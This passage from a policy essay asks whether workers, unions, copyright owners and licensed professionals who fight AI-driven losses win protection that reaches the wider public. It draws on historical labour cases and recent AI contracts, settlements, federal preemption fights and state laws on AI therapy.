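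The Reform Act of 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly. They quote Grey, who wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But they also note that in their model, giving the vote to only part of the population commits the rich to nothing unless the poor become a majority of voters, and in 1832 they did not. Poor labourers could not hold the new electorate to any promise, as they learned when Parliament passed the new Poor Law in 1834.

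Governments can also take votes back, although Acemoglu and Robinson's model is built on the assumption that they cannot. In their own history of France, all men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls, and a coup followed in 1851. People keep the vote partly because withdrawing it would provoke strikes and unrest, so if AI reduces workers' leverage, it could weaken even an established right.

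Another objection is that the rich may have had little money to promise in place of the vote. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that states lacked the capacity for redistributive taxation before they extended the franchise. Acemoglu and Robinson have also corrected the first formal result in their paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses the correction. Neither point affects the sums above, which only compare a payment that lapses with one that continues.

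### The Ten Hours Act

Protection can also spread without any change in who governs. In the 1840s British textile mills commonly ran for twelve hours a day or more, and women, teenagers and children did most of the work. Adult men wanted shorter hours too, but most MPs thought that a grown man should bargain for himself. The workers' short-time committees therefore campaigned to limit the hours of people Parliament was willing to protect. From May 1848, the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and workers aged 13 to 18 to ten hours a day in textile mills, but it set no limit for men.

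Men's hours fell anyway in many mills, because a single engine drove all the machines and the men who operated the spinning machines needed young assistants to mend broken threads. Once the women and teenagers had gone home, running the engine for the men alone was seldom profitable.

Some owners got round this by employing women and young workers in relays, so that none of them worked more than ten hours but the mill and the men carried on for much longer. A court allowed the practice in 1850. Parliament responded that year by requiring women and young workers to start and finish within the same twelve hours, with meal breaks, but in exchange it lengthened their working day to ten and a half hours. Three years later it closed a remaining gap by applying similar limits to children. It was hard to give shorter hours to some workers and not others, partly because of how mills worked and partly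 because Parliament stopped employers from using relays.

The mill workers also had powerful allies. John Fielden, an MP who owned cotton mills, took the bill through the Commons. Many landowning Tories supported it, some of whom resented the manufacturers who had campaigned against tariffs on imported grain. In the 1860s Parliament extended factory regulation to other industries. Aidt and Franck count limits on factory hours among the reforms that the 1832 Act led to, which would give the Swing rioters some indirect credit for them. But this depends on whether the riots helped bring about the 1832 Act, which is disputed, and on whether the Act contributed to the success of a campaign that mill workers had begun before it passed.

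### The Farmington disaster and workplace safety

In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. Miners in the state were already angry about black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. In February 1969 they began a strike that their national union had not authorised. About 40,000 stopped work, and they stayed out until the state passed a law to compensate miners with the disease. That December, Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which introduced limits on dust, more frequent inspections, compulsory fines and federal payments to miners disabled by black lung.

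A year later, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required most private US employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and empowered federal inspectors to enforce this. The miners had shown that workplace deaths could become a national political issue, and the coal act gave Congress a recent model of federal standards backed by inspections and fines. Other unions then pressed for similar protection for their own members.

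President Lyndon Johnson had already proposed a general law in January 1968, ten months before the Farmington explosion, but it failed in Congress. The explosion and the miners' strikes probably helped to revive the proposal.

The campaign for the coal act set a precedent for federal safety standards across most of the private sector, but the black lung payments it won have stayed limited to coal miners. Textile workers who developed brown lung, a comparable disease caused by cotton dust, never received a similar federal programme.

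### Coal and the mass vote

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal workers' power to stop energy supplies helped to win mass democracy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Industrial countries then depended on coal that came from a few districts and moved along fixed railway lines and through a few ports. A stoppage by miners, railway workers or dockers could halt factories and trains far away. Miners also worked underground in small groups that managers could not easily supervise, so the miners were used to making their own decisions.

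In Belgium in 1893, for example, miners and other workers joined a general strike for the vote. Within days parliament agreed to give every adult man a vote, though men with property or education got extra votes. The strikers had leverage because of their jobs, but men without that leverage also gained the vote.

In Mitchell's account, oil gave workers less power. It needs fewer workers than coal, most of them work above ground where managers can watch them, and if one port closes, a tanker can sail to another. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners.

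The mechanism is plausible, but coal can't have been necessary for mass democracy. Finland, which had no significant coal industry, adopted universal suffrage in 1906 after a general strike. Control of coal wasn't always enough to win, either. British miners stopped work for about seven months in 1926, and other unions supported them with a nine-day general strike, yet the miners went back to longer hours and lower pay. The government had prepared for the strike by organising emergency transport and volunteers. The two world wars also gave governments reasons to extend rights to people they needed as soldiers and munitions workers. Mitchell's argument explains one source of workers' leverage better than it explains democracy in general.

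### The pensions that stayed with veterans

After the American Civil War, Union veterans won one of the most generous welfare programmes of its time, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol describes in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992). In 1862 Congress granted pensions to soldiers disabled in the war and to the families of those who died. Veterans then organised, mainly in a national association, the Grand Army of the Republic, and the Republican Party competed hard for their votes. From 1890 a veteran with 90 days' service could claim a pension for almost any disability that prevented manual work, even if the war had not caused it. By 1906 the law treated old age as a disability.

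At its peak in the 1890s, the programme took more than 40% of the federal budget, and in 1910 it paid over a quarter of American men aged 65 and over. Yet the United States did not move on to pensions for everybody, as Britain and Germany were doing. It had no national old-age insurance until the Social Security Act of 1935, by which time most of the veterans had died.

A veteran's pension did not help neighbours who had not served, and clerks could check army records to decide who qualified. Former Confederate soldiers and immigrants who had arrived after the war got nothing. Since nobody could join the group later, the programme shrank as its members died.

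Skocpol argues that the pensions even made a general scheme harder to win. Party politicians had used them to reward supporters, and many middle-class reformers of the early twentieth century associated public pensions with corruption and did not want to give the same politicians a larger fund to distribute. It is hard to know what would have happened without the veterans, because the United States also had weak unions and courts hostile to labour laws. Still, the case suggests that narrow protection can use up public support that a general scheme would need.

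### What separates the cases

Some gains spread, possibly because the benefit is indivisible, the group has allies, the law takes a general form, or the group has leverage over something everyone needs.

| Case | Indivisible benefit? | Allies | General legal form? | Leverage | Who else gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing riots, 1830–32 | No | None who shared the labourers' aims | The Reform Act set a property threshold | Fear of violence, for a time | Possibly middle-class voters |
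| Ten Hours Act, 1847 | Largely, once Parliament banned relays | Landowners and some mill owners | No | Modest | Men in the same mills |
| Mine and workplace safety, 1969–70 | Partly | Other unions | Yes, in 1970 | Strong | Most private-sector workers |
| Coal and the vote, 1880s–1920s | No | Socialist parties and other unions | Yes | Very strong | Everyone who gained the vote |
| Civil War pensions, from 1862 | No | The Republican Party | No | Votes | Almost nobody outside veterans' families |

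A gain seems able to reach outsiders if it is either indivisible or written into a general law, without needing to be both. The Ten Hours Act was narrow, but it also shortened men's hours because most mills could not run profitably with men alone. Workplace safety was divisible, since inspectors could have protected miners and ignored everyone else, but outsiders benefited because Congress chose to write a second law for them. It is hard to see how a gain with neither feature, such as the pensions, would reach anyone else.

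Whether allies help win protection for everyone depends on what they want. One of the two main parties backed the veterans, but it wanted their votes and could get them with a payment to veterans. The miners' most useful allies were unions in other industries, which would gain nothing from a law that covered only mines.

A group's leverage affects how much it can win more than who benefits. Miners used theirs to win both general safety standards and payments for themselves, and American dockworkers later traded some of theirs for guarantees that covered only registered dockworkers. In disputes over AI, screenwriters have more leverage than translators, although a country can go a long time without new films. But a human check on medical translations would protect far more people outside the profession than a rule about film scripts would. The workers with the most leverage may not be the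 ones whose demands would help the most people.

All of this evidence comes from famous cases, which are a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 groups fought for protection and ten of them won something that spread. If historians wrote about all ten, but about only ten of the other 990, a reader would estimate the success rate at one in two when it was one in a hundred. Aidt and Franck reduced this problem within a single episode by comparing constituencies that had riots with those that had none. Nobody has done the same for a whole century of labour disputes, so there is no good estimate of how often narrow fights lead to general protection.

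British handloom weavers are a less celebrated case. More than 200,000 of them worked in the cotton trade in the 1820s, and power looms were destroying their livelihoods. They petitioned Parliament for years to regulate their wages, with support from John Fielden, who later sponsored the Ten Hours Act. But they worked in scattered cottages, employers could replace their cloth with mill cloth, and higher wages for weavers would not have shortened anyone else's working day. Parliament rejected their bill in 1835, and within a generation the trade had almost disappeared.

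## The view that organised losers will be bought off

The handloom weavers had little to bargain with. If they had been able to stop the mills, the owners might have found it cheaper to pension them off than to accept a law on wages. People who expect something similar with AI accept that threatened workers will fight and that some will win, but they doubt that the winners will keep fighting for anyone else. A company facing a union or a lawsuit needs only that one opponent to stop, and paying it usually costs less than protecting everybody. The group accepts a buyout, which is a payment or guarantee in return for ending its resistance, and the public loses the one ally that had money, staff and a reason to carry on.

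### A bargain that leaves the public out

Suppose AI costs a group of workers $3 billion and costs the public $6 billion, in ways few people notice. A general rule would prevent both losses but cost industry $8 billion. The group can spend $0.2 billion campaigning for the rule, with a 40% chance of winning. For simplicity, all the figures cover a single year.

The campaign is worth

0.4 × $3 billion − $0.2 billion = $1.0 billion

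to the group, and industry expects it to cost

0.4 × $8 billion = $3.2 billion.

Any payment between $1.0 billion and $3.2 billion leaves both sides better off than a fight would. At the midpoint of $2.1 billion, each side gains $1.1 billion by settling. The public gets nothing and loses a 40% chance, worth $2.4 billion, of avoiding a $6 billion loss.

An organised public could stop this deal by offering the group up to $2.4 billion to keep campaigning. Added to the $1.0 billion the group already expects to gain from the campaign, that would bring the total to as much as $3.4 billion, slightly more than industry's best offer. But, for the reasons Olson gave, nobody is likely to raise that money from the public.

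The example also suggests that asking for broader protection can make a buyout more likely. If the group asked for a rule that covered only itself and cost industry $3 billion, industry would expect to lose $1.2 billion and have little room to bargain. A broader rule would cost industry more, so industry could offer the group more to drop it.

### What can break the deal

The bargain gets harder when there are several groups to pay. Suppose four groups each lose $3 billion, and any one of them could run the same campaign with the same chance of success. Each will accept no less than $1.0 billion, and paying only three achieves nothing because the fourth would still campaign. Paying all four would cost at least $4.0 billion, which is more than the $3.2 billion that industry expects to lose, so industry fights. This assumes that the groups are no stronger together than alone. If a joint campaign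 had a 60% chance of success, industry would expect to lose $4.8 billion and could afford to pay them all.

To buy off a group, industry also needs a concession that is narrower than a rule protecting everyone. Cash is enough if that is what the group wants. But if nurses insist that a person watch the monitors on their ward, a hospital that agrees will protect the patients too, just as the Ten Hours Act shortened men's hours.

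Buying off a union also requires trust. Acemoglu and Robinson's point about frightened governments also applies to employers, who may stop paying once the threat ends. Automation makes this worse because the machines a union lets in may later weaken it. A union in this position should ask for the money at the start, or for a fund the employer can't take back. The employer also worries that the union may take the money and then fail to keep its members at work.

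Some people also want things money can't buy, such as a say in how they work or the survival of their craft. Members of the same group often want different things. A worker two years from retirement may be glad of a lump sum, while a 25-year-old colleague may prefer to keep the job.

### The longshore agreement of 1960

In the 1950s longshoremen on the US West Coast still moved much cargo by hand. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that limited the size of each load, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes made longshoremen handle the same cargo twice. Employers wanted to abolish these rules, which preserved jobs.

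The employers got most of what they wanted in October 1960, when the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented them, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the union. The agreement let employers bring in labour-saving machines and ended repeated handling. It set the basic gang for general cargo at about nine men, with four more only when cargo had to be loaded by hand. If the two sides could not agree how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied while the dispute went through the contract's procedures. The union kept the right to object to unsafe or exhausting work.

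In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million. The money went into a fund that the union and employers ran jointly, which gave the men some assurance that they would receive it. The employers had an assurance too, because they could withhold up to $13,650 for each day the union stopped work in breach of the agreement.

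The men's fortunes depended on their status at the hiring hall:

- **Fully registered men**, or A men, had first call on jobs and were the only longshoremen with a claim on the fund. It promised them 35 hours' pay a week if new methods cut their work, though not if trade declined. A man with 25 years' service could receive $7,920 in addition to his pension. Trade grew, so the wage guarantee was not needed, and in 1966 the A men shared out the unused money, at about $1,200 each.
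- **Partly registered men**, or B men, took the jobs that A men left, often the heaviest ones in the ship's hold. They had no share in the fund and no vote in the union, although they could hope for promotion. In 1963 the union and employers in San Francisco struck 82 B men off the register. Several of them spent years in court and lost.
- **Casual workers** got a day's work when the registered men ran out. They had no guarantee of any kind, and were the easiest to do without when gangs shrank.

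The fund was fixed, and if it ran short, everyone's benefits would fall in proportion. The A men therefore had both a financial reason to keep the B men out and the power to do so.

They also gave up influence in return for income. From 1966 employers could hire skilled machine operators permanently instead of through the union's hiring hall, and containers let employers move packing work away from the docks. Discontent with both changes contributed to a strike of about 130 days in 1971–72. The contract that followed guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, so some protection eventually reached men the first deal had left out.

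The case is good evidence that a strong union may settle on behalf of its core members, but weaker evidence that buyouts deprive the public of an ally. No general law on automation was close to passing in 1960, and people who bought goods shipped by sea probably gained from cheaper handling.

### The tobacco buyout of 2004

A general protection was under consideration when American tobacco growers settled. Since the 1930s the federal government had limited how much tobacco each farm could sell and guaranteed a minimum price. Owners could rent out the right to sell a given quantity, known as quota. By 2002 there were about 57,000 active growers, most of whom owned some quota and rented more, and about 359,000 quota owners who grew no tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. After 1997 the government cut the quotas for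 the two main types of tobacco by more than half. Growers had less to sell and paid higher rents, and many wanted the government to buy out the quota system.

Health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, supported both regulation and the buyout. Most of those involved expected to link the two, because farm-state politicians and health advocates might each accept the other's measure to get their own. In July 2004 the Senate passed a tax bill containing both. The House bill paid growers and quota owners without giving the FDA any new power. In October, negotiators from the two chambers kept the buyout but dropped the regulation, and the president signed the bill that month.

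Congress awarded quota owners $7 for each pound of quota and active growers $3 for each pound they were allowed to produce, in ten yearly instalments. The Congressional Research Service put the total cost at about $9.6 billion, with $6.7 billion going to owners and $2.9 billion to growers. Cigarette makers and other tobacco companies funded the payments, at about five cents a pack. An average North Carolina grower, who sold 45,000 pounds and owned a third of the quota for that amount, would have received about $239,000 over the ten years. Hired farm workers had no claim to the payments. The negotiators dropped $134 million in development grants that the Senate had approved for four tobacco states.

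Recipients could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum instead of relying on ten years of instalments. Cigarette makers stood to gain because analysts expected tobacco prices to fall by 20–30% without the guaranteed minimum. The buyout also ended the quotas, which some health advocates had liked because they held production down.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, nearly five years after the buyout. The buyout probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because opposition to regulation in the House was already strong. Growers who insisted on both measures in 2004 might have ended up with neither, and the 2009 law passed under a different president and Congress. But paying the growers separately removed the main reason farm-state members had to vote for regulation. This is close to what the bargaining example predicts, except that the public eventually got its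 rule.

### AI clauses in union contracts

Modern unions have been less willing than the longshoremen of 1960 to sell control over machines. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a six-year contract the following February. It won a 62% pay rise, but it also kept a human-in-the-loop rule, which bans equipment that runs without human control. Employers who introduce semi-automated cranes also have to add union jobs. Truck drivers and warehouse workers who handle the same containers have no rights under the contract.

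Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work when they decide credit and pay, and can't make writers use AI. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, but the contract doesn't require them to tell audiences. The rules also don't cover novelists, journalists or the freelance translators who write subtitles. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the writers' union, the Writers Guild of America, reserved the right to object.

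Actors struck that year too. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent and pay for a digital replica, an AI imitation of that actor's face or voice. Studios can still use a wholly synthetic performer who resembles no particular person, but they have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. These terms protect a well-known actor's likeness better than the jobs of background actors, because a studio could replace background actors without copying anyone.

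Both contracts were due to expire in mid-2026, which gave the unions a chance to reopen the subject after less than three years. Before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators discussed a fee that studios would pay when they used a synthetic performer instead of an actor. The press called it the "Tilly tax", after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood. The fee would discourage studios from replacing actors by making it more expensive. But it would also give the union income when actors were replaced, and if the union came to depend on that income, it might be slower to oppose the next studio that wanted to replace them.

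The dockworkers, writers and actors all won some influence over how their employers use machines, so the simple prediction that unions will take cash and leave is wrong. But these protections are narrow, and studios and port employers could grant them without accepting any duty to the public.

### Authors, newspapers and record companies

Copyright owners have mostly won money. The largest settlement came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies was not. That autumn Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), a guide from the Authors Guild, an American writers'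 organisation, a book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, it had an ISBN or Amazon identification number, and somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time.

Only 482,460 works qualified, although Anthropic had downloaded millions of files. Owners claimed 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog post for authors, gives the resulting sum:

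($1,500 million − $122.5 million in fees and costs) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,127 per work.

If a publisher still holds the rights, it normally takes half of the payment. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list and could expect about $21 million, while an author with one book could expect about $1,500. Many authors missed out because their publisher had never registered the book. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for this, and the Authors Guild has urged other publishers to do the same.

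The first payments, about 70% of the total or $2,203.56 per work, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. They covered claims with no dispute between author and publisher. The Authors Guild expects the rest to follow soon, because Anthropic launched on the stock market that month and the settlement required it to complete the fund within 30 days of the launch. One class member filed a late appeal in August, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), from a website that follows AI copyright cases, reports that both sides regard the settlement as in effect unless a court lets a late appeal go ahead.

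The settlement is an incomplete buyout. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or what Claude writes, and owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. About 100 authors and publishers opted out and have filed their own lawsuits.

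But the settlement also ended Bartz's chance to appeal the ruling that training was fair use, so a higher court will have to decide that question in another case. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it accepted no new limit on training. Alsup had certified the group of authors only for the piracy claims, so the settlement could hardly have changed the rules on training for everybody. Even a victory on training would mainly have helped copyright owners.

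Licensing deals have followed the same pattern. In 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let OpenAI use its articles for a reported $250 million or more over five years. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 but licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, so a company can take money from one AI developer while suing another. Reporters do not automatically get a share of the income from these deals. *Le Monde* promised its journalists a quarter of such income, while staff unions at *The Atlantic* and Vox Media complained that managers had not consulted them.

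Record companies sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner with both, and the record companies were planning licensed services with them. Artists on their labels could choose whether to take part. Unsigned musicians had no part in those negotiations, and several independent musicians have filed their own lawsuits.

| Agreement | Who is covered | What they won | Who is not covered |
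|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast docks, 2025 | Dockworkers under the union contract | Pay and limits on automation | Truck drivers, warehouse workers |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Screenwriters under the guild contract | Limits on AI in credit, pay and assignments | Other writers, subtitle translators, viewers |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Performers under the union contract | Consent and pay for replicas | Performers outside the contract, viewers |
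| Anthropic settlement, 2026 | Owners of listed books who filed claims | About $3,127 per work | Authors of unregistered books, readers |
| News licences | Publishers that sign | Fees | Most freelancers and small papers, readers |
| Music licences | Record companies and artists who opt in | Fees and some control over use | Unsigned musicians, listeners |

The unions won more influence than the copyright owners did, probably because a strike gives workers leverage over future production, whereas a lawsuit over past copying can end with a payment for that copying. None of the six agreements gives the public a right of its own, although viewers or readers may benefit if the rules keep more people writing and performing.

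### State AI laws and the offer of carve-outs

American states have passed many of the country's AI rules, and since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to override them with federal law. To win votes they have offered carve-outs, provisions that satisfy one group while the law leaves others unprotected. If organised losers are easy to buy off, these offers should have worked.

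In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a particular concern because her state had recently passed a law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation. At the end of June she agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The ban would last five years and exempt several kinds of law, including those on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses.

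However, the exemptions covered only state laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents pointed out that companies could claim almost any effective law imposed such a burden. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The vote exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban, since Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. Still, two of the conditions that can make a buyout fail were present. The groups that the carve-outs were meant to satisfy could not trust them, and there were a great many opponents. Governors and attorneys general also stood to lose their own authority, and it is hard to think of an exemption that would compensate them.

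Republicans tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress passed no override. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the order, Trump also asked for a federal law to override state rules, except those on child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

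Two new proposals appeared in June 2026. One was a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left laws on their use alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws it would have overridden, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Authors and illustrators have an obvious interest in such summaries. In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor under state laws into a ceiling. Labour unions and consumer advocates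 also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The White House proposed a more direct trade a few days later. It would get a three-year override of state AI laws, and Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses, and a requirement for online age checks. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that Blackburn led the work on the text. Parents' groups and performers, whom the 2025 compromise had offered exemptions, would now get federal laws of their own, while people worried about AI in hiring or lending would get nothing comparable.

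The trade brought in new opponents, because free speech groups disliked the online safety bills, and it did not quiet some existing ones. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, attacked the White House over the possibility of blocking state AI laws (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*). States kept passing new AI rules (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). By mid-July the House had passed a package of online child safety bills (Miller, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*, 2026). If parents' groups can get a law without accepting an override of state laws, the White House has less to offer them.

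In September senators were working on a broader exchange. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Rules on unsafe models would protect people in general, so this was not a carve-out. But by the end of the month the talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

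By early December 2026 Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan now have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would preserve state protections for minors, state rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. In November Trahan called for a version that would also let states keep any rule stronger than the federal one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects for that version.

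So far, carve-outs have not won enough support. Pressure has worked better in at least one state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The federal government got this result without paying anyone or changing federal law.

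The original FRONTIER Act text also gives some support to the buyout view. It would keep states' protections for children, who have determined defenders, but limit state rules on audits and incident reports, which might protect almost anybody but have no group that would naturally defend them. If Trahan's change survives, it would largely answer this objection.

### What a settlement can pay for

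A buyout need not end a group's resistance. In the bargaining example, a payment of $2.1 billion would pay for ten more campaigns. Winning once also gives a group experienced negotiators and evidence that industry will pay.

The Anthropic settlement did build something of this kind. The administrator contacted owners connected with 99.5% of the eligible works, and owners claimed 91.3% of them, compared with around 10% in a typical case of this type. Authors who had never met now know that they share a grievance and which organisations act on it. Their lawyers are due to receive about $101.6 million, which gives other firms a reason to take similar cases. But the amount Anthropic paid is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the payment was for pirating books. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys its books and scans them owes authors nothing further.

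The actors' contract has had a clearer effect on outsiders. SAG-AFTRA then backed a 2024 California law that gives performers outside the union some protection against contracts that sign away their digital replicas. The union had good reason to want the law, since studios could otherwise have saved money by hiring performers without its protections instead of its members.

Whether a group fights again depends largely on what it sold. The longshoremen signed a fixed-term agreement and kept their union, so they could strike in 1971. The authors sold only their claims over past conduct and can still sue over future conduct. Tobacco growers sold their quotas permanently. After 2004 they had no buyout left to seek, and the health groups had to find votes for regulation elsewhere.

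## The view that licensed professionals and human operators protect the public

Tobacco growers could sell their quotas because a quota was only a right to an income. An occupational licence, the state permission a person needs to do certain kinds of work, also carries duties to other people. States justify licences as a way to keep clients safe, and many professionals believe the same rules can now protect clients from AI. If they are right, therapists who fight to keep their own work also protect their patients, who then don't need to campaign for themselves. When Illinois restricted AI in therapy in 2025, a lobbyist for the state's social workers called the law "a win for both public protection and professional integrity", according to IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department.

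Supporters of this view think a person brings judgement. A doctor, for example, can notice what a patient's file leaves out. A professional also owes a duty to the client, and a licensing board can end the career of anyone who neglects it. If something goes wrong, the client has somebody to sue. A person can also refuse an order. An insurer could change its software overnight to reject twice as many claims, but if 200 doctors have to approve the rejections, it must persuade 200 people to risk their licences. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point about police officers.

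### What each kind of rule forbids

The oldest kind of rule bans unlicensed practice. Nobody may practise medicine without a licence, so a company can't sell an AI system as a doctor. But depending on how the law defines practice, the company may still be able to sell the same system as a source of general health information. The ban also doesn't settle how much of the work a licensed doctor may hand over to a machine.

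Scope-of-practice rules list the tasks that each profession may perform. Legislators wrote most of them to set the borders between professions such as nursing and medicine, but a legislature can use the same method to reserve a task for people, even inside a licensed clinic. AI can still be used for any task the list omits.

Protected titles, which only licensed people may use, are a weaker safeguard because a chatbot that can't call itself a psychologist can still give the same advice under another name. The Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to regulators in all 50 states about chatbot characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as mental health professionals. A company could meet an objection to titles by renaming the characters.

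Human-in-the-loop rules require a person to make, review or be present for a decision or operation. Under mandatory sign-off, a decision takes effect only once a person approves it, but AI may do all the earlier work and even select the cases the person sees.

Some rules require a person to stay with a machine while it runs, but that person may have little to do except watch. American airliners must carry at least two pilots, even though the autopilot does much of the flying, and unions have sought a similar rule for driverless taxis.

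Staffing minimums require employers to keep a minimum number of people on the job. In California, a hospital needs at least one nurse for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward. The hospital can buy software that monitors patients, but it can't staff the ward with fewer nurses than the ratio requires. The ratio doesn't determine whether a nurse can overrule the software.

### Illinois's law on AI therapy

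The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect in August 2025, combines several of these rules. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and are fully responsible for what it produces. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions independently, but it may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it.

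NASW-IL (2025), the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, described the Illinois bill against AI therapy as its own initiative when the Senate passed it 56 to 0. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) openly lists the jobs of the state's mental health workers among the law's protections, along with patients and vulnerable children. The law protects clients from products that imitate therapy without clinical supervision, but people who can't find or afford a therapist may lose a substitute.

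The Illinois law leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on AI apply to a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist, according to the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before using AI on a recorded session, an Illinois therapist must get written consent and explain the tool's purpose, but does not have to say where the recording goes. The abstract cites evidence that patients' consent to AI note-taking fell from 81.6% to 55.3% once they knew what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies were involved.

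It is less clear whether the ban covers a general chatbot that someone consults about depression. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, but it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The company behind Ash, a mental health support app, blocked users in Illinois, while general chatbots stayed available there. Some people may therefore have lost a specialised product and turned to one with fewer safeguards.

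IDFPR investigates suspected violations and, after a hearing, can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation. It doesn't appear to have announced any fines. A single fine of that size would hurt a therapist in private practice far more than a large technology company.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In California, a health workers' union and associations of psychologists and family therapists sponsored a bill for a similar ban (California Legislature, 2026). Only one legislator voted against it in the final votes, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

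### Laws on insurance denials

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Reviewing 300,000 requests at that speed would take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

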